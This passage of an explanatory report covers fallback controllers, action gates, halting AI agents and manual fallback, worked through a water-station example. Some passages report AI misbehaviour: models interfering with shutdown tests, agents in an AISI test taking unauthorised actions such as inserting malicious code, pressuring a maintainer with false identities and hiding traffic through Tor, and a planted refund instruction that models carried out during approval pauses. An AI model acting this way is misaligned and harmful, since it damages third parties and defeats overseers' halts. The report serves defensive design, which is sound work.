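25 s × 0.10 m³/s = 2.5 m³.

The PLC prevents the overflow if the monitor switches with 3 m³ of space left, but with only 2 m³ left the tank overflows even though the PLC works correctly. The designer should also allow for worse conditions than usual. If the town stopped drawing water altogether, the tank would gain 3.75 m³ in those 25 seconds.

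A simple sum is enough for a tank, but the recoverable region of a power grid or a vehicle is much harder to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how engineers can work out the switching conditions in advance, which leaves little to compute during operation, or have the system calculate them as it runs. Some systems that calculate them as they run use a stored safe plan if the calculation takes too long, so a slow check cannot delay the fallback indefinitely.

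A cautious switching rule hands control to the weaker backup controller more often than necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, that reduces unnecessary switches by letting the backup pass limited information to the complex controller.

### The station's 60-second budget

The whole response has to finish within the process safety time. If the agent stops communicating just after sending a heartbeat, with 6 m³ of space left and the pump running, the station responds as follows.

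| Step | Time taken | Time since the fault | Water gained since the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watchdog counts three missed heartbeats | 15 s | 15 s | 1.5 m³ |
| The PLC takes control | 5 s | 20 s | 2.0 m³ |
| The inlet valve closes | 20 s | 40 s | 4.0 m³ |
| Margin | 20 s | 60 s | 6.0 m³ |

The response uses 40 of the 60 seconds. The time budget assumes that only the valve works, in case the pump's breaker sticks and the motor keeps running.

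Now suppose an operator must approve the switch and needs 30 seconds to read the alarm and decide. The response then takes 70 seconds, and about 1 m³ of water spills before the valve closes. Sending a heartbeat every two seconds reduces the total to 6 + 30 + 5 + 20 = 61 seconds, which is still too long. Sending one every second reduces it to 58, which leaves a margin of two seconds but causes many more false alarms.

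It is better for the operator to decide after the switch than before it. The station shuts the inlet automatically, and the operator then has up to three hours to decide how to resume filling before the town is down to its last hour of water. If the operator must decide first, a 70-second response with the same 20-second margin requires 9 m³ of empty space in the tank, so the agent would have to stop filling 3 m³ earlier.

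### When the agent gets control back

A Simplex monitor can also return control to the complex controller once the process has recovered. If it uses the same water level for switching in both directions, control may flip back and forth as the level moves around that mark. The station therefore needs a return condition well clear of the one that triggered the switch. For example, the agent might get control back only when:

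- the tank has at least 60 m³ of space, which the town takes about 20 minutes to draw;
- two level gauges have agreed for ten minutes, and the agent's heartbeats have arrived without a gap;
- the agent has read the current level, and the gate has discarded every command issued before the switch;
- an operator has seen why the switch happened and approved the return.

The designers could drop the requirement for operator approval before the agent resumes after a brief loss of the radio link, because a lost link is little evidence of how good the agent's judgement is. After a dangerous command, however, ten minutes without trouble is poor evidence that the agent will not repeat it.

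### Google's cooling controller and its successors

Google used many of these mechanisms in its data centres. In 2016 it began using an AI system, built with its subsidiary DeepMind, that recommended cooling settings to operators. The operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so Google let the AI control the equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it worked. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted combination to the data centre. They list eight safeguards:

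- continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety limits;
- automatic failover to a neutral state after a breach;
- smooth transfer, so that a failover causes no sudden changes;
- verification of each action in the cloud and again by the local control system;
- constant communication between the cloud and the site;
- estimates of uncertainty, which remove actions the AI has little confidence in;
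- conventional rules on site as a backup;
- a human override that takes precedence over the AI.

The resulting design resembles Simplex, with a complex controller in the cloud and a conventional one on site. Its timing suits cooling because conditions change slowly. At the water station, a controller that acted every five minutes would miss the 60-second emergency, and only a faster local device could prevent the overflow.

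Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40 per cent from the earlier system, which only advised operators. Google deliberately limited the autonomous version to a narrower range of settings, which may explain part of the gap, but the two figures may also use different baselines. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the failover or the override was used, so their account is better evidence of how the system was designed than of how it performs in a fault.

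*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) tested a related system at two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The system saved about 9 per cent of energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Before each decision, the software sampled 100,000 permitted actions and discarded those that it predicted would break a limit, such as a maximum temperature. Luo and colleagues note that software can guarantee that a command stays within its range, but it can only predict whether the resulting temperature will stay within limits, and the prediction may be wrong. The building's own management system therefore ran separate safety checks and could change a command before passing it on.

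*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists further uses, including a system that tunes four gas turbines and another that cools the equipment sites of TELUS, a telecoms company. Two other data-centre studies did not control live equipment. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) trained an AI on a simulated copy of a real data centre and penalised it whenever the air reaching the computers left the range of 18 to 27 °C. The penalty discourages actions that would breach this range during training but does not block them in operation. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimated possible savings from past records. Its recommendations broke none of the coded limits because the search had already excluded any that would. None of this later work shows whether Google still runs its 2018 system.

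### Do gates stop agents from finishing their work?

Recent experiments have measured what happens when a gate blocks a language-model agent's commands. Most of them use τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow a written policy. The results are better evidence about how agents respond to blocked commands than about the control of equipment such as pumps.

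Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a gate can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. In their airline tests, the booking software carried out any well-formed command, even one the policy forbade. As a result, 78 per cent of failures left wrong data without an error message. Reddy and colleagues added four small programs that compared each proposed change with the database and the policy. Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

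Most of the improvement came from tasks where a gate had refused something, which is evidence that the gates caused it. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26 per cent of tasks, up from 8 per cent. *NOMOS* (2026) also found that a gate improved success on airline tasks, mainly by making the agent more consistent.

The four gates differed greatly in accuracy. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates and tested them on the same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Their gates brought no improvement in the shop tests, where the software already rejected many forbidden commands.

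*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result over 2,970 runs. The gate was itself a language model, which either accepted each proposal or returned it with a criticism. The guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as agents without a gate, yet completed at most about 5 per cent of tasks without breaking a rule. Some of the extra tokens came from a planning stage that the unguarded agents lacked, so the gate alone probably caused a smaller increase.

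The study's best-known figure, that the gate intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, should be read with caution because it comes from the larger of the two models on the shop tasks, where that model completed 21.5 per cent of tasks and broke a rule in nearly all of them. Most violations involved customer or order numbers that the agent had invented, and a gate that checks only text detects these poorly. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that rejects any identifier the agent has not obtained from an earlier database query.

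The two studies used different models and tests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the gate's design. Other results suggest that the design matters. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small language model acting as the gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but only by holding back 78 per cent of the agent's calls. In a set of office tasks, no attack succeeded with or without the gate, but the gate lowered task success from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

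LeanGuard, whose rules are ordinary code, had a smaller effect on customer-service tasks. Unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, while guarded agents carried out none. Average task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the gate only refused a call. When it also explained which rule the call had broken, success fell to 70.9 per cent, a drop that is not statistically significant. In a separate test of attack resistance, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because many of those tasks required changes.

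Checks can also save time. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) tested agents that operate graphical interfaces and found that removing the fail-safe defaults lowered success by 7 percentage points and added 46 seconds to the average run. Without a limit on retries, the agents completed 188 tasks instead of 185, but the average run took 417 seconds instead of 112.

Neither Reddy's gates nor Sah's were fully fail-closed. If one of Reddy's gates crashed, the command went through. Sah's gate accepted the agent's latest proposal after three refusals in a row. Sah and colleagues later recalculated their results as if the gate had failed closed by ending the run at the third refusal, and only one successful run was lost.

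### When the plant is already outside its limits

A strict gate, which admits only actions with fully safe results, can keep a plant in an unsafe condition. Suppose the station's operating limit is 700 m³ and the tank holds 720 m³. The agent can open a drain in short bursts that each remove 8 m³, so it needs three bursts to get below the limit. The first would leave 712 m³, which is still too high, so the gate rejects it and the tank stays at 720 m³.

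Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this problem in a simulated electricity network with overloaded lines. Their gate tries each proposed command on a copy of the simulation and compares the result with the present state. It admits the command if no new line becomes overloaded and no overloaded line gets worse. In symbols, let S be the set of overloaded lines before the command and σᵢ the overload on line i, with S′ and σ′ᵢ for the state afterwards. The rule is then:

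S′ ⊆ S, and σ′ᵢ ≤ σᵢ for every line i.

The gate returns one of three verdicts. PASS means no overloads remain, SAFE_PROGRESS means some remain but the rule holds, and FAIL means the agent must propose something else.

A simpler gate that admits any command that lowers the total overload could let a second line become overloaded. Suppose line A is overloaded by 20 units, and a command would leave lines A and B overloaded by 9 each. The gate would admit the command because the total falls from 20 to 18. Zhou and colleagues prove that changing the formula for the score doesn't solve this. Any single score must rank the two states or treat them as equal, so the gate would admit a move between them in at least one direction. One direction overloads line B, and the other raises the overload on line A from 9 to 20. Their own rule forbids both moves.

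They tested the gates on three situations that needed several commands to fix, with seven runs of each.

| Gate | Full recoveries in 21 runs |
|---|---|
| No gate | 1 |
| Admits only fully safe results | 0 |
| Admits a lower total overload, best version | 9 |
| Admits any result with no newly overloaded line | 20 |
| Admits results under the full SiLR rule | 21 |

Over a wider set of 24 situations, the full rule recovered all 120 runs. The gate that checked only for newly overloaded lines recovered 113, the best total-score gate recovered 96, and the strictest gate recovered none. Zhou and colleagues also gave the gates 42,410 unsafe actions in states with both voltage and overload problems. The gate that checked only for new overloads admitted 63 per cent of them, and the full rule admitted none. Checking a command took at most 30 milliseconds.

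These results depend on how Zhou and colleagues chose the situations. They generated 600 and used 24 in the main test, all of which a reference planner could fully repair with several commands. In another 252, the planner could not remove every violation, and the perfect score does not cover those. The rule would also refuse a repair that had to overload another line for a moment, even if no other repair existed.

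The working version of the rule is slightly looser than the formula. To allow for coarse controls, it lets an existing overload grow by 5 per cent at each step, so a line's overload could grow by almost 48 per cent over eight steps. An agent can also satisfy the rule with tiny changes that never fix anything. A station using such a gate would still need a deadline after which the backup takes over.

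### What a gate cannot catch

A gate enforces the rules its designers wrote, even when those rules are mistaken. The baggage gate that was wrong 40 times out of 42 applied its rule correctly every time. Sankar and colleagues proved mathematically that their gate applies its rules exactly as written, but people still had to review and correct those rules by hand.

Rules that check each command alone can also miss a harmful combination. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is given a protective medical marking and a lawful route across the front line, and then has its cargo list amended to include ammunition. Each step looks acceptable by itself. At the station, an agent might raise the target level, silence the high-water alarm and start the pump, and an operator sometimes has reason to do each of these. The gate needs a record of earlier commands to detect the dangerous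 combination. The system built by Kekatos and colleagues kept such a record, also checked location and message content, and stopped every attack in their simulations.

A gate with correct rules can still approve a dangerous command if its data is wrong. For example, if the level gauge reads 500 m³ when the tank holds 720 m³, the gate will approve a command that floods the yard. LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if the gate's information matches the real system, and SiLR assumes that its simulation reproduces the live network exactly. During the Iberian blackout, the state of the grid changed within seconds, so even an accurate simulation could have been out of date by the time a command took effect.

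LeanGuard's guarantee also requires every command with real consequences to pass through the gate. General-purpose tools make this difficult because an agent that can run any instruction on a computer may be able to reach the pump in ways that nobody listed. LeanGuard blocks such tools because it cannot predict their effects. At the station, the gate should hold the only password that the PLC accepts, and the network should carry no other traffic from the agent to the PLC. As further protection, a float switch wired directly to the pump's breaker cuts the power when the water reaches a fixed height, regardless of which program sent the command or what the level gauge reads.

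## How does an operator halt an agent, and does the halt hold?

The float switch at the station cuts the pump's power only when the tank is almost full. An operator who notices trouble earlier has to stop both the pump and the agent that commands it. For decades, engineers have had standard ways to stop machines, but the methods for stopping an agent are newer and less dependable.

### Stopping the pump

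The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

At the station, the pump should stop before the inlet valve closes. If the valve closes while the pump is running, the pump overheats and the fast-moving water sends a pressure surge through the pipe. Once the pump has stopped, the valve has to close to keep water from running back from the tank through the idle pump. The valve should close first only if the pump won't stop, for example because its breaker is stuck.

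| Stop category | What happens at the station | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0: remove power at once | The motor coasts to rest while a spring closes the valve | Nothing enforces the order |
| 1: controlled stop, then remove power | The PLC slows the pump over 10 seconds, closes the valve over the next 20, and cuts the power | The PLC must work for another 30 seconds |
| 2: controlled stop, power stays on | The same sequence, but the pump remains ready to start | A stray command can restart it |

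A category 1 stop adds little water. If the flow falls evenly from 0.15 m³/s to zero over 10 seconds, it averages 0.075 m³/s, so the tank gains:

(0.075 − 0.05) m³/s × 10 s = 0.25 m³.

Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 1 suits an impending overflow, while category 0 is better if someone's sleeve is caught in the pump's shaft. Category 2 is for pauses in normal work. Pausing an agent usually resembles a category 2 stop, because the agent keeps its passwords, its connections and any work it has already queued.

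### What each kind of halt leaves running

An operator can cut off an agent at several points between the model and the pump.

| Halt | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw write access | New commands to the pump and valve | The agent still reads levels and makes plans, and the PLC carries out commands it has already accepted |
| Revoke credentials | New logins | Open sessions, and access tokens that devices accept until they expire |
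| Cut network links | Traffic between the agent and the station | The agent's program, commands already past the cut, and any second route such as a mobile modem |
| Cut access to the model | New decisions | Actions the model has already chosen, automatic retries and scheduled jobs |
| End processes | The agent's program on that machine | Jobs on other machines, and any service that restarts the program automatically |
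| Stop sub-agents | Delegated parts of the task | The parent agent, which may create more sub-agents, and commands already in a queue |

None of these halts stops a pump that is already running, so the operator's halt button should also start the category 1 stop.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on halting agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents had acted without authorisation. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. It warns that ending the AI process may not be enough, so organisations should also be able to quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model. The agent's program then receives no new decisions from the model and cannot send the ones it already has over the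 network. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The network cut has to disconnect only the agent. If the agent and the operator share one link to the station, cutting it also leaves the operator unable to read levels or stop the pump. The agent should therefore have its own connection.

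Revoking an agent's credentials may not take effect immediately. Suppose the agent holds a token that is valid for an hour, and the operator revokes it after five minutes. A device that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept it for another 55 minutes. The NCSC recommends the shortest practical lifetimes, but even a five-minute token lasts longer than the station's 60-second process safety time. The NCSC also suggests using a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the credentials to each request so that the agent never holds them. The operator can then withdraw access at the proxy, and the agent's next request will fail.

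Sub-agents make it harder to know whether a halt is complete. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which an operator suspends the AI's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The piece argues that a withdrawal of authority must reach every delegated process and queued job. This requires a current list of sub-agents, and the halt should first remove the parent's ability to create more.

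In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a halt must work without the agent's cooperation. The gate, the proxy and the PLC should enforce it. Some proposed laws would require a single "kill switch", which would have to cut the agent off at several of these points at once.

### Following one "open valve" command

Suppose the agent is about to refill the tank. It sends "open valve" at 14:03:00 and plans to start the pump once the valve is open. The gate approves the command immediately and passes it to a radio gateway that contacts the station every five seconds. The next contact is due at 14:03:04. The operator orders a halt at 14:03:01.

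Most of the halts in the table are now too late to stop this command. The gate has already checked the agent's access, and the command no longer depends on the agent's program or the model. Unless something else blocks it, the PLC will receive the command three seconds after the halt. The valve will then open fully with the pump off, and water will run back out of the tank.

| Where the command is | Until when | What can still stop it |
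|---|---|---|
| In the agent's program | 14:03:00 | A refusal by the gate |
| In the gateway's queue | 14:03:04 | Deleting it, or cutting the radio link |
| At the PLC | The valve starts to move | A check in the PLC |
| At the valve | 14:03:24, when the valve is fully open | Only a new command to close the valve |

A simple check in the PLC can catch commands that were issued before a halt but arrive after it. The PLC keeps a counter, and every command carries the counter's value at the time the agent issued it. If a halt raises the counter from 7 to 8, the PLC discards an "open valve" command that carries a 7.

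The halt has to reach the PLC before the command does, so the gateway should send halts ahead of ordinary messages. If it sends everything in order of arrival, the valve will start to open before the halt reaches the PLC. The PLC must then compensate by closing the valve again.

Giving each command an expiry time is useful but would not solve this case. The lifetime has to be longer than the gateway's five-second interval, or many ordinary commands would expire before delivery. "Open valve" is only four seconds old when it reaches the PLC, so it would not have expired.

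The operator's screen should therefore show "halt requested" at first, and change to "halted" only when the PLC reports the new counter value, a stopped pump and a shut valve.

### Six agent frameworks and a four-part definition of a stop

Actions can also outlast a halt inside the agent's own software, without any slow radio link. Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library that passes the model's chosen actions to tools. Frameworks usually include ready-made ways to pause for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions really prevent further actions. He divided a working stop into four requirements:

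- during an approval pause, no action that the pause should cover takes effect before the decision;
- an action that somebody has rejected never takes effect;
- when a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once;
- once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further action of that run takes effect.

An action counts as taking effect once the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it has handed an email over for delivery. Khan inferred these requirements from function names, the frameworks' documentation and advice to developers. The frameworks' makers never promised them as a formal specification, so some of the failures may be deliberate design choices, though the outcome is the same for an operator who presses "reject".

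Khan first tested the frameworks without any AI model, which removed the model's randomness and isolated each framework's own behaviour. Each test was a tiny program of ordinary functions, in which the "action" was an entry in a log. He decided in advance what would count as a failure, ran the program, and checked whether the entry appeared before or after the stop. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

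| Failure | Frameworks in which Khan found it |
|---|---|
| A parallel action takes effect during an approval pause | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| An action repeats when the run resumes | LangGraph, LangGraph.js |
| An action takes effect after cancellation | All six, including CrewAI |
| An action takes effect after the framework reports a timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework |

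CrewAI is not in the first row because its human review happens only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to bypass.

Khan ranks the first failure as the most serious. Suppose the station's agent proposes two actions in the same step, raising the target level and opening the valve. The framework pauses the first for the operator's approval while the second runs on a parallel branch. The operator rejects the plan, but the valve is already opening. A faster operator could not prevent this, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject the plan.

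Khan tested when this happens by generating 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, and found that a pause stops the workflow only after the current step has finished. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the pause, in the same step, took effect before the decision. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval.

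Actions repeat on resume for a different reason. LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from its beginning, so it repeats anything the step did before the pause. Repeating "open valve" is harmless if the valve is already open, but repeating "raise the target by 50 m³" raises it by 100 m³ in total. Three of the other frameworks avoid this repetition by saving completed work.

Whether a cancellation works can depend on how a programmer wrote the tool. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool written so that the framework could interrupt it stopped cleanly. When the same tool ran on a separate thread, independently of the main program, it kept running after the framework had reported the cancellation. An operator can't tell from a "cancelled" message which kind of tool was running.

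The frameworks differ most in how they handle timeouts. The OpenAI kit does not allow its built-in time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which at least avoids suggesting that the limit would stop the tool. With CrewAI, the caller waits past the deadline and receives the timeout report only after the action has taken effect.

Khan also ran the tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes that records each completed step. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but parallel actions still went ahead during an approval wait, and some actions took effect after a cancellation or timeout. Khan does not count the parallel actions as a departure from Temporal's documented behavior, because the documentation doesn't suggest that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others.

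### How often do models trigger the failure?

The approval failure matters only if a model proposes several actions together. Khan used ten invented tasks to measure how often this happens, each offering the model one consequential action and two harmless lookups. GPT-4o proposed the consequential action alongside a lookup in 14 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent. In tests through other access routes, the rates were 8 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3, 2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4-flash.

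He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each model 100 times on each of the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. The consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 9% |
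| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 | 0% |

Whenever a model proposed the actions together, the consequential one ran despite the pause. This is close to the result expected from the earlier tests, because Khan's program put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The differences in the table therefore reflect how often each model proposed the actions together, and the overall rate of 18 per cent applies only to three tasks that Khan chose because they trigger the failure. Results for GPT-4o were similar on two other frameworks, where the action ran despite the pause in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

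The pattern was different on tasks that Khan did not write. On τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions, which is more dangerous, in 9 of its 52 batches, while Claude never did.

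The type of task seems to matter a great deal. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, and the model proposed both actions together in all 500 runs. Refilling the station's tank also takes two actions, opening the valve and starting the pump, so a pause that covers only one of them would be a poor safeguard.

An attacker can also provoke the failure. Khan hid a refund instruction in a customer-support ticket and gave the ticket to each of four models 100 times. GPT-4o proposed the refund together with harmless lookups 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash never. All 121 of these refunds went through while the framework was waiting for approval.

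There is less evidence from real deployments. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, six involving repeated actions, five involving parallel approvals and two involving cancellation. In one, an agent workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None described the most serious failure, in which an action takes effect while a person is still deciding whether to approve it. Such cases might go unnoticed, but for now the evidence for them comes from Khan's own experiments.

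### SoundGate

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program outside the framework that must release each consequential action before a tool carries it out. Unlike LeanGuard, it doesn't judge whether a command complies with a policy. It checks whether the run is still active and whether a person has made the necessary decision. For each request it works through these steps:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
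2. If SoundGate has already released the action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it and record the release.

Cancellation takes precedence, so a late approval cannot revive an action from a halted run. To recognise duplicates, SoundGate needs a label that stays the same when the software repeats an action, such as "morning refill, open valve". If the software generates a new label for every attempt, SoundGate will treat a repeat as a new action. If two different actions share a label, SoundGate will refuse the second.

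With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. SoundGate also blocked the failures that Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. In a separate test of 20 customer-service tasks with automatic approval, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

Khan used a proof tool to confirm that a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision logic, limited to one request at a time, meets the four requirements. Khan then used another tool to search about 75 million possible states of a version that handles simultaneous requests, and found no violation. A further proof extended the result to any number of runs and actions. Finally, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on the model and the actual program, and their responses never differed.

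This last step is testing, not proof, so the mathematical guarantee covers the model but not every line of the running program. The checks still exposed two faults that ordinary tests had missed, including one that could have released the same action twice.

Like LeanGuard's guarantee, all of this depends on every consequential action passing through the gate. Connecting a tool to the gate takes only about 20 lines of code, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it. If the developer misses one, its actions go ahead unchecked. Khan's stronger arrangement uses the operating system to block all network traffic from the tools except traffic to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which somebody is likely to notice. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions, and Khan built and tested these protections only on Linux.

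SoundGate alone would not make the station's halt complete, because it controls the moment when software hands over a command and cannot recall one it has already released. In the earlier example, it could release "open valve" at 14:03:00 and then correctly refuse everything else from the agent while that command waited in the radio gateway. The station would still need the counter in the PLC.

It also refuses a halted agent's request to stop the pump, as a crashed action gate would. If SoundGate is unreachable, the tools must not act. Both rules are sensible for a payment, which can wait, but at the station they are safe only if the PLC can stop the pump without the agent.

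### Google Cloud: an off switch that took 40 minutes

A halt that works may still come too late. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had a worldwide outage that lasted about three hours. The failure was in ordinary, non-AI software for which engineers had already built an off switch.

Two weeks before Service Control failed on 12 June, Google had added new checks to the program, which enforces limits on how much customers can use. Engineers released the change region by region, but the faulty code ran only when it received a particular kind of policy data (Congdon, 2025, *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*), so the gradual release never triggered it. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields spread to every region within seconds, and Service Control began to crash repeatedly, according to Cyber Security News.

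The new code had a "red button" that could switch off the faulty part. According to Google's timings, reported in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, engineers began to investigate within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40, so about 30 of the 40 minutes came after the engineers knew what was wrong.

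According to BTW Media's *one policy every region*, part of the difficulty was that Google engineers had to distribute the switch, which existed before the outage, through the systems that were failing. Service did not return as soon as the switch took effect. Most regions recovered within two hours, but one large US region took longer because its database was overloaded, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

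If the station's pump ran for 40 minutes before a halt took effect, the tank would receive 2,400 s × 0.10 m³/s = 240 m³ more than the town drew. It has room for 6 m³, so 234 m³ would spill. The halt therefore needs to be set up in the PLC before any fault, with a button on site that works without the control centre. A drill should measure the time from pressing the button to the pump stopping, because an installed switch may still be too slow.

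### The AI Security Institute: one hour to contain, three days to notice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to halt AI agents on 28 July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

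In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI cautions that the unusual test conditions make it hard to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The halt began when AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Within minutes, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. This response combined three of the halts described earlier, on processes, network links and model access.

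An hour is a reasonable time to halt many machines when the problem is unfamiliar, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. For up to three days, nobody used the halt because nobody knew it was needed. AISI's general security monitoring found the traffic later, and no system monitored the test itself as it ran. AISI is now introducing live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's permitted scope. In August, the NCSC also suggested that organisations run autonomous agents only during office hours at first, when more people are available to supervise them.

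Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left on other people's systems. One agent had posted public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove this material after the halt. The water-station agent can also leave behind a target level above the tank's rim, so the halt should reset the target.

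## Can people run the system once the AI is off?

After an operator halts the AI agent, the pumping station still has to supply a town. A company can keep the power to override an AI system while losing the ability to operate the plant without it. The people, instruments and skills required to run the pump by hand for the next two days can all disappear during years when nobody needs them, even if the halt button still works and the operator still has the authority to use it.

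### What manual fallback needs

Suppose nobody works at the water-transfer station, and the nearest technician is 90 minutes away by road.

| Requirement | At the station | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| People on site or in reach | One technician, 90 minutes away | A storm closes the road, or three stations need the same technician |
| Instruments independent of the AI | A mechanical gauge on the tank | The only level display runs on the agent's software |
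| Authority | The technician may start the pump without asking | Only a manager can approve it, and the phones are down |
| Written procedures | A card beside the pump | The instructions are on a server that has failed |
| Working local controls | A switch on the pump and a handwheel on the valve | A contractor removed them during an upgrade |
| Practice | The technician has filled the tank by hand this year | The technician has only watched the agent do it |

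If the agent fails with the pump off and the tank full, the technician arrives to find 450 m³ left, enough for another two and a half hours. But the technician would arrive too late to prevent an overflow if the pump were left running. A pump that runs unattended for 90 minutes adds 540 m³ to a tank with room for 6 m³, and the yard floods in the first few minutes. Only the automatic devices at the station can meet the 60-second limit.

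The town's comfortable margin also depends on a full tank. An agent that saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap might let the tank fall to 240 m³, which lasts 80 minutes. The technician would then arrive ten minutes after the tank ran dry, even with the same staff and equipment as before. To preserve the manual fallback, the utility could keep three hours of supply (540 m³) in the tank, allowing 90 minutes for travel, 30 minutes to assess the situation and an hour in reserve. The agent could then use only the top 180 m³ to shift pumping to cheaper hours, so the utility's electricity bill would be higher.

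### Bainbridge's ironies

The last requirement, practice, is the hardest to keep. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, and engineers still use her argument. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to include handling abnormal situations. Automation also removes the routine adjustments that kept the operator in practice. When something fails, the plant is probably behaving strangely and needs a more skilled operator than usual, but the person who takes over is out of practice.

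Operators lose physical skill, among other things. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring a process instead of controlling it may perform like a beginner. That operator also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

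Operators also forget knowledge they don't use. Even one who remembers the plant perfectly needs time to learn its current condition. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If the station's tank was half full when the agent failed, the technician would arrive with 30 minutes of water left. The tank would be empty if working out what had happened took that long. One pump and one valve should take less time to understand, but a regional grid could take more.

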